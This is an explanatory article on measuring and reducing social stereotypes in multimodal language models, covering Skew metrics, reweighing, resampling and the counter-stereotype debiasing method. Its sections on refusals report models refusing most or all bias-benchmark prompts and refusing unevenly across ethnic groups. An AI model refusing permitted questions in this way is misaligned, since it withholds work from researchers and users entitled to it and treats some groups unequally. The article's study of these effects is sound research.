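# Anti-stereotype data reweighting and loss adjustment in the fine-tuning of multimodal models

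## Stereotypes in multimodal models and the idea of weighting training data

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models learn social stereotypes from their training data. One group of methods tries to remove these stereotypes through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. During fine-tuning, the developer makes examples that contradict the stereotype appear more often or gives them more weight than the rest.

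*Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, a paper by Cheng, Guo and colleagues from the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, describes a typical example of the errors these remedies address. The researchers showed LLaVA-7B, an open MLLM, a photograph of medical staff and asked how many nurses were in it. There were two, one of them a man. LLaVA reported one female nurse, with her coordinates in the picture and a confidence of 96 per cent. Explicit rules are poor at catching such errors because the answer looks like any other. In this field, "male" is called a social attribute, a perceived group label of the person shown, like "old" or "East Asian". "Nurse" is a social concept, a label that the model assigns to the person, like "belligerent" or "good student". LLaVA's error was to associate the concept "nurse" too strongly with the attribute "female".

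LLaVA-7B is now an old model, but newer models still have the problem. It is harder to measure in them because they often refuse direct questions about the people in a picture. On SBBench, a common bias benchmark, GPT-5 refused 83 per cent of the sampled prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) avoids these refusals by attaching a face as the user's own photo and then asking for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. The photo influenced the results in all 20 models tested, with mechanics appearing more often in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. On a scale from 0, meaning no difference between the sexes, to 100, the largest possible difference, GPT-5 scored about 15 for its stories. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, scored 48, the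 same as the older LLaVA-1.6-7B, so newer models are not necessarily fairer. Some part of any such score is noise, since two finite batches of stories never match exactly.

The photos in that experiment came from different people. For a tighter comparison, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of each of 48 real workplace photographs, changing the face but keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. When asked to pick a salary bracket for the person, the models still chose higher brackets for the male versions, and GPT-5 showed the widest gap.

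### How a multimodal model learns

An MLLM has three parts. An image encoder, commonly a vision transformer, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. LLaVA's connector maps them directly into the space of word embeddings, while that of Qwen-VL, another open model, is a small cross-attention module. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

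At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the instruction and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these steps:

$$P(y_{1:T} \mid x_{ins}, x_{img}; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{ins}, x_{img}; \theta)$$

Here $x_{ins}$ is the instruction, $x_{img}$ the image features and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

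$$L(y, x_{ins}, x_{img}; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{ins}, x_{img}; \theta)$$

Suppose the correct answer is the single token "nurse". If the model gives it a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a woman, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.1 for a picture of a man in the same uniform, the loss is 2.30.

This formula does not account for fairness. If most nurses in the training data are women, a model lowers its average loss by using gender to predict the job whenever the rest of the picture leaves it unclear. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trace the harm to disproportionately high probabilities for tokens that fit a stereotype. They prefer to correct those probabilities while the model generates text, because retraining needs costly data and computation. The methods that follow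 change the model itself, despite that cost.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training pushes the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can rank photographs by how well they match the phrase "a nurse", and can place photographs of women higher, but unlike an MLLM it generates no text. Many debiasing methods for CLIP work on the similarity scores between images and texts. Cheng and colleagues point out that these methods do not carry over to MLLMs, which are trained to predict the next token.

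### Stereotyped association and unequal accuracy

A model that calls a male nurse a doctor is unfair because it applies a stereotype. A medical model can also be unfair without having learned a stereotype, for example if it reads chest X-rays less accurately for one group of patients than for another. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) draws this distinction for text models. It defines association bias as a systematic difference in how a model encodes expressions that refer to social groups, and empirical fairness as equal performance for the members of those groups.

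Removing a bias from a model can fail to make it fairer, as a thought experiment by Cabello and colleagues shows. In an imaginary country with four regions, people use the name of a neighbouring region as a term of abuse. Southerners say "northern" when they mean something bad, northerners say "eastern", and so on. A program that classifies statements as positive or negative will learn to treat "northern" as a negative word. Removing that association to be fair to northerners doesn't help them, because they never use the word this way, and it harms southerners, because the program now misclassifies their complaints. Cabello and colleagues also compared standard measures of bias and fairness across widely used language models and found no correlation.

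Those were text models of 2023 or earlier, but recent results for vision-language models show a similar pattern. In Hirota and colleagues' experiments, InternVL3-38B wrote far more gendered stories than Molmo-7B (42 against 27 on the scale above), yet its accuracy on exam questions varied less with the user's gender (0.9 against 3.4). *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) reports a larger difference between tasks within a single model. When MiniCPM-o 2.6 had to choose between "his" and "her" for people pictured at work, its error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. On ordinary questions about pictures of people, the gap was 0.3 points.

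The two problems require weighting the training data differently. To weaken an association between group and label, one gives more weight to examples with an unexpected pairing, such as men who are nurses. If the goal is to even out accuracy, the extra weight goes to the group for which the model is least accurate, whatever the labels.

### Reweighing: expected share over observed share

The idea of correcting associations through weights is older than multimodal models. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, worked with tables of people, each with a binary sensitive attribute $s$ (sex, say) and a binary label $c$ (accepted for a job or rejected). If attribute and label were independent, the share of any pair would equal the share of the attribute times the share of the label. They give every example the ratio between that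 expected share and the share that the data really contain:

$$W(s, c) = \frac{P_{exp}(s, c)}{P_{obs}(s, c)} = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s, c)}$$

Their example has ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were accepted, so the acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points. Half of the applicants are women and 60 per cent of all applicants were accepted, so if acceptance were independent of gender, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the applicants. They make up 20 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

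| Group and outcome | Count | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, three out of five count as accepted in both groups, so the difference is zero, and nobody's label has changed. The same paper also tries a blunter method, "massaging", which relabels one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected. The table also shows a weakness of weighting, which is that a single rejected man now counts double, along with anything peculiar about him. The rarer a pair is, the more the correction depends on a few examples.

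For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders offer a version that samples the data instead. It duplicates or drops people in each of the four cells until the cell reaches its expected size, here three, two, three and two people. A variant called preferential sampling duplicates or drops the people whom a preliminary model scores nearest the border between acceptance and rejection. In their experiments on census and crime data, massaging and preferential sampling stood out for reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

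Researchers have also used this kind of weighting to fine-tune language models. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained text models to recognise which groups a hostile passage targets. They multiplied terms of the loss by factors that offset the imbalances in their data, and cite Kamiran and Calders for the approach.

### Resampling and loss weighting

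Resampling changes how often an example appears in training, while loss weighting keeps the frequency the same and multiplies the example's loss by a factor, so that its errors have a larger or smaller effect on the model. In theory the two methods are equivalent, because showing an example twice adds the same amount to the total loss as showing it once with its loss doubled.

In practice, loss weighting and resampling can give different results, because training does not compute the total loss. Instead, stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a few random examples, computes the direction in which the parameters should move to lower the loss on them, and takes a step in that direction. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, examined how the two methods affect the individual steps. Suppose a group forms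 60 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the dataset, so its loss weight is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. With loss weighting, the group appears in one draw out of ten and moves the model six times as far as it otherwise would. With resampling, it appears in six draws out of ten and moves the model by the ordinary amount each time. The average movement is the same, but the group's contribution to the variance of the steps, before subtracting the squared average, is six times as large under loss weighting.

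In a toy problem with these proportions, one parameter and two low points in the loss, the weighted version started close to the better low point but jumped to the worse one after a few steps, while the resampled version stayed near the better one. A smaller step size makes the jumps smaller, but An and colleagues find that loss weighting can still settle more often at the worse point. It is uncertain how widely these results apply, because the proofs cover simple one-dimensional losses and a weight of 6 is large. With weights close to 1, the two methods should behave similarly. Resampling also has a drawback, since a model that sees the same few pictures repeatedly may memorise them.

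### Why balanced data may not be enough

If unbalanced training data cause a model's stereotypes, the obvious remedy is to train on balanced data. Several groups have built counterfactual datasets for this purpose. The images in each set are meant to be alike except for the social attributes of the person shown, so that every nurse appears as a man and as a woman, young and old, and so on. Direct fine-tuning means training a model further on such a dataset with every example weighted equally.

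In a perfectly balanced dataset, the observed share of each pair equals the expected share, so Kamiran and Calders's formula gives every example a weight of exactly 1 and reweighing becomes the same as direct fine-tuning. That would be fine for a classifier trained from scratch, but an MLLM already has associations before fine-tuning, and a formula based only on the new data cannot account for them. Cheng and colleagues compare the situation to acidic water, which needs an alkali to neutralise it, not more plain water. Their method, counter-stereotype debiasing, therefore bases its weights on the model's answers, using Skew, which measures how far the model over- or under-assigns a concept to a group.

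Equal weights do not quite mean equal influence, so the analogy overstates the case a little. With cross-entropy loss, the size of an example's gradient on the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. The male nurse at 0.1 therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as the female nurse at 0.9, even without weighting. Direct fine-tuning already puts more emphasis on the model's mistakes, but it is unclear whether this is enough in the short training that such models get. Evidence from before the MLLM era gives some hope that modest measures can help. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that fine-tuned models inherit the biases of their pretrained models, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct this, often with negligible loss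 in performance.

One could also deliberately collect a dataset with more male nurses than female ones, but models' biases can differ in direction as well as strength. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four open models pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see and made them guess it. For hairdressers, 92 per cent of whom are women in the United States, all four guessed "male" at least 88 per cent of the time. For nurses, Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 67 per cent of the pictures, while a LLaVA model guessed "male" for 58 per cent. Guessing a gender from a job is a different task from guessing a job from a face, so these figures do not contradict the example of the overlooked male nurse. But they make it risky to assume that adding male nurses would correct every model's bias.

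## How skew in a model's answers is measured

Cheng and colleagues measure a model's bias by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and counting which groups it assigns to each label too often or too rarely. The result depends on the pictures, the question and the formula, and all three have weaknesses.

### The CMSC dataset

Cheng and colleagues built their own image dataset, the counterfactual dataset with multiple social concepts (CMSC). It has 48,134 images for training and 12,019 for testing, each labeled with one of 18 concepts. Five concepts concern personality (compassionate, belligerent, authority, pleasant and unpleasant). Six concern a person's role at work or at home, such as tool user, weapon user, family and earning money. The other seven concern education, including middle school, university, science and bad student. Every image is also labeled by gender (male or female),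 age (young or old) and race (White, Black, Indian, Southeast Asian, East Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino). The largest earlier dataset of this kind, SocialCounterfactuals, has 171,000 images but covers only occupations.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures of fictional people from descriptions with blanks for race, gender and age. With seven races, two genders and two ages, each concept has 28 versions. The researchers first generated 100 images for each of the four combinations of gender and age. They then redrew each person in all seven races using prompt-to-prompt control, which changes a single word of the description while keeping most of the picture the same.

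For the test set, this produces 18 × 28 × 100 = 50,400 images, of which the researchers kept fewer than a quarter. They used CLIP to remove images that matched their description poorly, and three experts voted to remove those that were blurred or indecent. If the images for one group were poor, the researchers discarded the whole set. About 670 test images per concept remain.

### A forced choice that names race, gender and age

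For each image, Cheng and colleagues give the model a list of concepts and ask which one fits the person, "based on the race, gender, and age of the face". The model must choose one, and "I can't tell from the picture" is not on the list. This forced choice makes answers easy to count.

The wording is a problem, though, because it instructs the model to use attributes that a fair model should ignore. A model that would normally recognise a scientist by the lab coat may use gender instead because of this instruction, so the scores could overstate the bias that users meet in practice. The 2024 version of the paper gives a neutral example, "What is this person's occupation?", but the untrained models' scores are identical in both versions, so it is unclear which wording produced them.

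A forced-choice question can test for skew without mentioning the attributes. In *ModSCAN*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed the model two faces side by side, matched for age and race but differing in gender, and asked where the nurse was. The photos were tightly cropped, so clothing offered few clues, and the researchers shuffled the faces' left and right positions.

### From LinkedIn's rankings to Skew

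The formula comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, wanted to know whether LinkedIn's search for job candidates showed recruiters enough people from each group. They divided a group's share of the top results by its desired share, for example its share of all qualified candidates, and took the natural logarithm. In their example 40 per cent of the qualified candidates are men, but only 20 of the top 100 results are. The ratio is one half and its natural logarithm is −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the logarithm to base 10.)

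Cheng and colleagues replace the top results with the images to which the model assigns a concept, and the desired share with the share among images that truly have it. For attribute $a$ and concept $c$:

$$\text{Skew}_{a|c} = \log\frac{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}}{\gamma_{a|c}}$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}$ is the share of people with attribute $a$ among those the model classifies as $c$, and $\gamma_{a|c}$ is their share among those labelled $c$ in the dataset. Suppose women are half of the nurses in a dataset but 90 per cent of the people a model classifies as nurses. Then Skew is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 for women and ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61 for men. Both shares shift by 40 points, but the two values differ in size because Skew depends on the ratio of the model's share to the dataset's, which is 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men.

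CMSC has 11 attributes and 18 concepts, so a model gets 198 such values. To summarise them, Cheng and colleagues take the highest and the lowest Skew for each concept and average each over the set $C$ of all concepts:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\max_a \text{Skew}_{a|c} \qquad \text{MinSkew@}C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\min_a \text{Skew}_{a|c}$$

MaxSkew@C is the skew of the most favoured group, averaged over concepts, and MinSkew@C is the same average for the most neglected group. A model with no skew scores zero on both. The table shows four possible results for the concept "nurse", with gender as the only attribute.

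| People the model calls nurses | Skew, women | Skew, men | MaxSkew | MinSkew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% women, 50% men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% women, 10% men | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 10% women, 90% men | −1.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 100% women | 0.69 | −∞ | 0.69 | −∞ |

### What the summary scores leave out

Skew is zero for a model that labels every picture correctly, but it is also close to zero for one that answers at random, because random answers spread each concept over the groups in the same proportions as the balanced dataset. With about 670 answers per concept, chance will still favour some race slightly, so a guessing model should have a MaxSkew@C a little over 0.1. Skew should therefore be reported with accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on general benchmarks, but not how often the models picked the right concept in CMSC.

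The second and third rows of the table have the same summary scores, although one model favours women as nurses and the other favours men. Training that reversed a stereotype without changing the size of the skew would leave both scores unchanged. Only the separate Skew values show which way a model leans.

The last row is a practical problem because if the model never calls a man a nurse, the share of men is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the average over all concepts. Geyik and colleagues warn that the calculation may need an adjustment for this. Cheng and colleagues don't mention one, and the choice of adjustment can greatly change the result. If a programmer replaced a zero share with one in a million, a race with a true share of one seventh would get a Skew of about −11.9, which by itself would lower an average over seven concepts by 1.7.

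Even without zeros, MinSkew@C can depend on very few pictures. Cheng and colleagues report a value of −3.87 on the education concepts for the untrained Bunny-8B, an open MLLM, which corresponds to a group with about 2 per cent of its true share. For a race with 95 images in a concept, that is roughly two pictures, and two more would raise that concept's Skew by 0.69.

LinkedIn's version, by Geyik and colleagues, compares groups that don't overlap, such as men and women. Cheng and colleagues take the maximum over genders, races and ages together, which creates another problem because rarer groups can reach higher values. If a model labelled only women as nurses, Skew for women would be 0.69. If East Asians made up 30 per cent of those nurses, where an equal share would be 14 per cent, their Skew would be 0.74. MaxSkew would then be 0.74, which reflects the milder distortion rather than the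 complete exclusion of men.

### A score above the maximum

No group can make up more than 100 per cent of the people to whom a model gives a concept, so Skew has an upper limit:

$$\text{Skew}_{a|c} \le \log\frac{1}{\gamma_{a|c}}$$

The limit is ln 2 = 0.69 for a gender or an age group with half of the images, and ln 7 = 1.95 for one of seven equally common races. MaxSkew@C is an average of values no higher than 1.95, so it cannot exceed 1.95 either. Yet Cheng and colleagues report a MaxSkew@C of 3.98 for the untrained LLaVA-7B on the education concepts. With natural logarithms, this means the favoured group's share was about 54 times its true share, which for a true share of one seventh would be more than 700 per cent of the images.

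The paper doesn't specify the base of its logarithm, but no common base would allow a value of 3.98. The limit is log₂ 7 = 2.81 in base 2 and 0.85 in base 10. The base would have to be about 1.63 or less.

Unequal shares could raise the limit, because a rare group can become over-represented by a larger factor. The favoured group would have to make up about 1.9 per cent of a typical education concept in natural logarithms, or 6.3 per cent in base 2, and also receive every one of the model's answers for it. The published chart of the dataset's balance covers concepts, genders and ages but not races, so some imbalance is possible, though redrawing each picture in seven races and discarding whole sets should keep the races close to equal. In the 2024 version, the descriptions of older people with a middle-school or high-school education mention only a White male. Even if the researchers used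 those descriptions literally, every other race would still have a share of one fourteenth in these two concepts, which gives a limit of ln 14 = 2.64.

One combination that would fit is Skew calculated in base 2 for all 28 combined groups, such as young East Asian women, which would give a limit of log₂ 28 = 4.81. But this contradicts Cheng and colleagues' count of 198 pairs, which is 18 concepts times 11 single attributes.

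LLaVA-7B's scores are also inconsistent. It scores 2.50 on personality, 2.22 on responsibility and 3.98 on education, but 1.48 on CMSC as a whole, and an average over all 18 concepts must lie between the averages of its parts. The overall test may have offered the model a different list of concepts, which could change its answers but would not explain the 3.98. Either the calculation differs from the published definition or the 3.98 is wrong. Comparisons between two versions of a model may still be informative if both scores were calculated in the same way, but these group scores can't reliably be converted back into shares of people.

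### Whether the test pictures are a fair test

Cheng and colleagues also test their models on SocialCounterfactuals and FairFace. SocialCounterfactuals is synthetic, like CMSC, and its makers set aside a fifth of it for testing. Cheng and colleagues compared the realism of CMSC and SocialCounterfactuals using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a batch of generated images is from a batch of real ones in the features an image-recognition network extracts. In samples of 1,000 images from each, CMSC was slightly closer to real photographs (24.35 against 27.17).

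FairFace consists of 108,000 real photographs from Flickr, with labels for gender, race and age. It has no labels for concepts such as occupation, so Cheng and colleagues adapted the occupations from SocialCounterfactuals. The test can show whether a model assigns "nurse" to some groups more than others, and using only a face is arguably a good way to isolate the stereotype. But the people's real occupations are unknown, so there is no correct answer, and a low Skew could mean that the model has become fairer or that it now guesses.

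CMSC has intended answers, and its makers claim that when race, age and gender vary across the images for a given concept, "all other elements remain identical". This is plausible for race, where prompt-to-prompt control starts from the same picture. It is less plausible for gender and age, because those images come from separate runs of the generator and share only a description.

For the three school concepts, the published descriptions differ in more than the person's age. The young university student sits on a campus lawn with a laptop and books. The older person with a university education is in their sixties, with "simple, worn-out clothing" and "rough, calloused hands", and nothing in the description refers to a university. The 2024 version described this person's education as "limited to middle school". A model that assigns such a picture to middle school is interpreting the clothes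 and hands as intended, but Skew counts the answer as a bias against old people with degrees. If the model always did this, everyone it placed at university would be young.

Such details can greatly affect bias scores. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier paper by Hirota and others, altered parts unrelated to gender in photographs from four widely used benchmarks. Hiding a tenth of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed bias scores by up to 175 per cent for models that generate text and up to 43 per cent for CLIP variants. The paper recommends reporting this sensitivity along with the bias score, because a benchmark free of such cues is very hard to build.

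### What refusals do to the score

All of these measures depend on the model giving an answer. When Hirota and colleagues drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, five recent models refused between 35 and 100 per cent of them. On the prompts from ModSCAN, GPT-5 refused 49 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 98 per cent. Open models also refused, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B at 94 per cent. The count includes answers such as "Unsure" because they are useless for comparing groups, although "Unsure" is the best answer when the question is whether a stranger looks like a thief.

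Refusals distort Skew if they are more common for one group. For example, suppose a model is shown 100 pictures of female nurses and 100 of male nurses. It correctly identifies all the women as nurses, but it refuses to answer for half of the men and identifies the other half correctly. Among the people it calls nurses, 100 are women and 50 are men, so Skew is 0.29 for women and −0.41 for men, and the model appears to stereotype nurses as women. If the analyst first removes the 50 refused pictures from the dataset, the true shares change too and Skew is zero. The same answers can therefore look biased or fair depending on a step that papers often leave out. Cheng and colleagues give no refusal rates, though the older open models they tested probably refused less often.

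In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) found uneven refusal when they asked six vision-language models identical questions about people of five ethnic groups. Refusal rates ranged from 0 to 65 per cent across groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 per cent of the questions about pictures of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. The pictures were synthetic, but the gaps for Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL persisted with real faces from FairFace.

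Hirota and colleagues' test avoids this problem by using the face only as the user's photo, and none of the models they checked refused. Its 0-to-100 scale is based on the total variation distance, which adds up how far each group's share is from an equal share. If 90 per cent of the nurses appear in stories for female users, the score is 80, and if all of them do, it is 100. The score can no longer be infinite, but it still doesn't show the direction of the bias.

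The new test measures whether a user's face influences a story, not whether the model would overlook a male nurse in a photograph. Hirota and colleagues found that bias scores on their three tasks hardly correlated with one another (between −0.11 and 0.21), so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. They left out age because it can be reasonable to answer a child and an adult differently.

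Researchers who keep the direct questions could treat refusal as a separate result. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using text models. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Adding the refusals back to the data did not reveal this gap. Most of the automatic raters that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones rated polite refusals as harmless, so the additional refusals of prompts about North Koreans made the bias against them appear smaller. The HurtLex word list did register a difference, but only because it contains the word "can", which the software found in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the bias in the remaining answers, with a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer.

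## How counter-stereotype debiasing turns skew into sampling rates and loss weights

Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD), the method of Cheng and colleagues, reduces a model's Skew values to one number per picture, then uses that number to adjust how often the picture appears in training and to multiply the picture's loss.

### Acid, alkali and water

In the analogy with acidic water, balanced data are the plain water, because a dataset with equal numbers of male and female nurses doesn't indicate which group the model is biased against. Data dominated by male nurses would be the alkali that neutralises the acid. Cheng and colleagues think it impractical to collect such data by hand because each model has different biases, so they compute the imbalance from the model's answers.

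The analogy only works if the old training data keep their influence during fine-tuning. Suppose a model's representation of a nurse were the average of all the nurses in its training data, and 90 per cent of those 10,000 nurses were women. Adding 10,000 nurses, half of them women, would lower the share of women to 70 per cent, and another 10,000 would lower it to 63 per cent. Further balanced batches would bring it closer to 50 per cent but never reach it. If the first added batch were instead 90 per cent men, the share would fall to exactly 50 per cent. A second such batch would lower it to 37 per cent, so the amount of added data matters as much as its gender ratio.

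Neural networks do not average in this way. Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, as Wang and Russakovsky found for older image models. With enough training on balanced data, the old bias might disappear, in which case mirrored data would push the model past neutral. The analogy is most convincing when fine-tuning is too short and gentle to overwrite much, which is probably true of CSD.

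### One Skew value for each picture

Each picture in CMSC has a gender, an age and a race, so there are three Skew values for its concept. CSD uses the one that is furthest from zero and keeps its sign:

$$\text{Skew}(P_i) = \text{Skew}_{a^*|c_i}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_i} \left|\text{Skew}_{a|c_i}\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the training example, $c_i$ is its true concept, and $A_i$ is its set of three attributes. For a young White woman labelled as a nurse, the candidates are the Skews of "young", "White" and "female" for the concept "nurse".

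The value assigned to each picture describes groups rather than that individual picture. If the model labels too few men as nurses, every picture of a male nurse gets the same negative gender Skew, even if the model easily labels it correctly. Cheng and colleagues call such pictures "overlooked", but the model may have overlooked only some of them.

Choosing the largest absolute value also favours negative skew values, because skew for a gender with half of the pictures cannot rise above 0.69 but has no lower limit. If a picture shows someone with one strongly preferred and one strongly neglected attribute, the neglected one usually determines the value.

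### The resampling algorithm

Before each epoch (one pass through the training data), CSD builds a new list of pictures. It uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and Cheng and colleagues set both to 1.

1. Start with an empty list, and set a counter to zero for every pair of attribute and concept.
2. Take the next picture and look up its Skew.
3. If the Skew is positive, draw a random number between 0 and Skew + $\tau_1$. Add the picture to the list only if the number is greater than the Skew.
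4. If the Skew is zero or negative, add the picture to the list. Then add the absolute value of its Skew to the counter for the attribute and concept that supplied it.
5. If that counter now exceeds $\tau_2$, add the picture a second time and reset the counter to zero.
6. Go back to step 2 until no pictures are left, then train on the list.

Assuming that every number in the range is equally likely, the probability of keeping a picture with positive Skew is the part of the range above the Skew divided by the whole range:

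$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\tau_1}{\text{Skew}(P_i) + \tau_1} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{Skew}(P_i)}$$

The counter makes duplication gradual. At a Skew of −0.3, it reaches 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, so every fourth picture appears twice and the average is 1.25 copies. Below −1, each picture passes the threshold on its own, so every picture appears twice. The algorithm never adds a third copy, and the reset discards any excess, so a picture from a group with a Skew of −1.1 appears as often as one from a group with a Skew of −3.9.

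### Social Fairness Loss

The other half of CSD, the Social Fairness Loss (SFLoss), borrows from research on class imbalance, where developers give a larger loss to examples of rare classes. Cheng and colleagues replace the frequency of the class with Skew:

$$E_{fair} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\text{Skew}(P_i)}\, L(y^i, x^i_{ins}, x^i_{img}; \theta)$$

$L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for one example and $N$ the number of examples. With natural logarithms, the exponential cancels the logarithm in the definition of Skew:

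$$e^{-\text{Skew}_{a|c}} = e^{-\log(\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}/\gamma_{a|c})} = \frac{\gamma_{a|c}}{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}}$$

The SFLoss weight is the group's true share of a concept divided by its share in the model's answers. This is almost the same as the weight in Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, P(s)P(c) / P(s, c), which simplifies to P(s) / P(s | c), the group's share of the whole dataset divided by its share among people with the label. In a balanced dataset, a group has the same share of every concept as of the whole dataset, so the numerators are equal. The denominators differ because SFLoss uses the labels that the model assigns instead of those in the data.

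This equality depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't specify. If the code computed Skew in base 10, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights in the nurse example would fall from 9 to 2.6, and in base 2 it would rise to 24.

### The nurse example

In the earlier example, women were half of the true nurses but 90 per cent of the people the model called nurses. Skew was 0.59 for women and −1.61 for men. We assume that race and age have no larger Skew, so gender is the deciding attribute.

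The loss weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for a picture of a female nurse and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.0 for a picture of a male nurse, which is 9 times as much. The resampling algorithm keeps each picture of a female nurse with probability 1 / 1.59 = 0.63 and includes each picture of a male nurse twice, which is about 3.2 times as often. Using both methods gives a picture of a female nurse an average weight of 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35 and a picture of a male nurse a weight of 2 × 5.0 = 10, which is about 29 times as much.

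The table shows how the two corrections behave at other values of Skew.

| Skew | Predicted share ÷ true share | Average copies per epoch | Loss weight | Copies × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.30 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| −0.69 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| −1.61 | 0.20 | 2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| −3.87 | 0.02 | 2 | 48 | 96 |

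The last row uses the untrained Bunny-8B's average MinSkew on the education concepts. Resampling is modest even there, but the loss weight is 48, and a predicted share of zero would make the weight infinite. Cheng and colleagues mention no upper limit.

This comes on top of the larger gradients that a model's mistakes already produce. If the male nurse's gradient is nine times as large before any weighting, as in the earlier example, CSD raises the ratio to about 260 to 1.

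### Are two corrections one too many?

Resampling and loss weighting are usually alternatives, because applying both in full overcorrects. In the example from An and colleagues, either method alone gives the under-sampled group its correct influence of 60 per cent, but both together would give it 95 per cent.

That argument does not carry over directly to CSD, because An and colleagues knew the right proportions in advance. CSD aims for a model with zero Skew, and there is no formula for how much extra weight on male nurses will achieve this. SFLoss alone gives men 90 per cent of the total weight among nurses, whereas the model's answers are 90 per cent female. Resampling raises men's share of the weight to 97 per cent. In the averaging example above, 90 per cent was exactly right when there was as much new data as old, but nobody knows how strongly fine-tuning affects a model relative to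 its earlier training. The larger correction from combining SFLoss with resampling may therefore be too large, or it may not.

Measuring Skew again before each epoch would make a large correction safer. Once women's share of the model's predicted nurses fell to 60 per cent, the combined ratio would drop from 29 to about 2, and at 50 per cent it would be 1. The model could still overshoot within an epoch, but the next measurement would then reverse the weights. Cheng and colleagues write that the resampling takes place before every epoch and that the weights adjust dynamically, but their algorithm has no step for measuring Skew again, which would require running the model on all 48,134 training pictures. They also do not give the number of epochs. With a single epoch, or with Skew measured only once, the ratio would stay at 29 to 1 throughout training.

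In tests, adjusting both sampling rates and loss weights reduced Skew more than adjusting either alone. But the summary scores cannot show whether a model has become biased in the opposite direction on some concepts.

### When attributes conflict

Choosing one attribute per picture can give the wrong result for people who belong to both a preferred and a neglected group. Suppose that of every 100 people a model calls nurses, 90 are women, including 6 Black women, and 3 are Black men. Suppose also that the dataset has seven equally common races and that age plays no part.

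| Group | Share of true nurses | Share of predicted nurses | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 90% | 0.59 |
| Black people | 14.3% | 9% | −0.46 |
| Black women | 7.1% | 6% | −0.17 |

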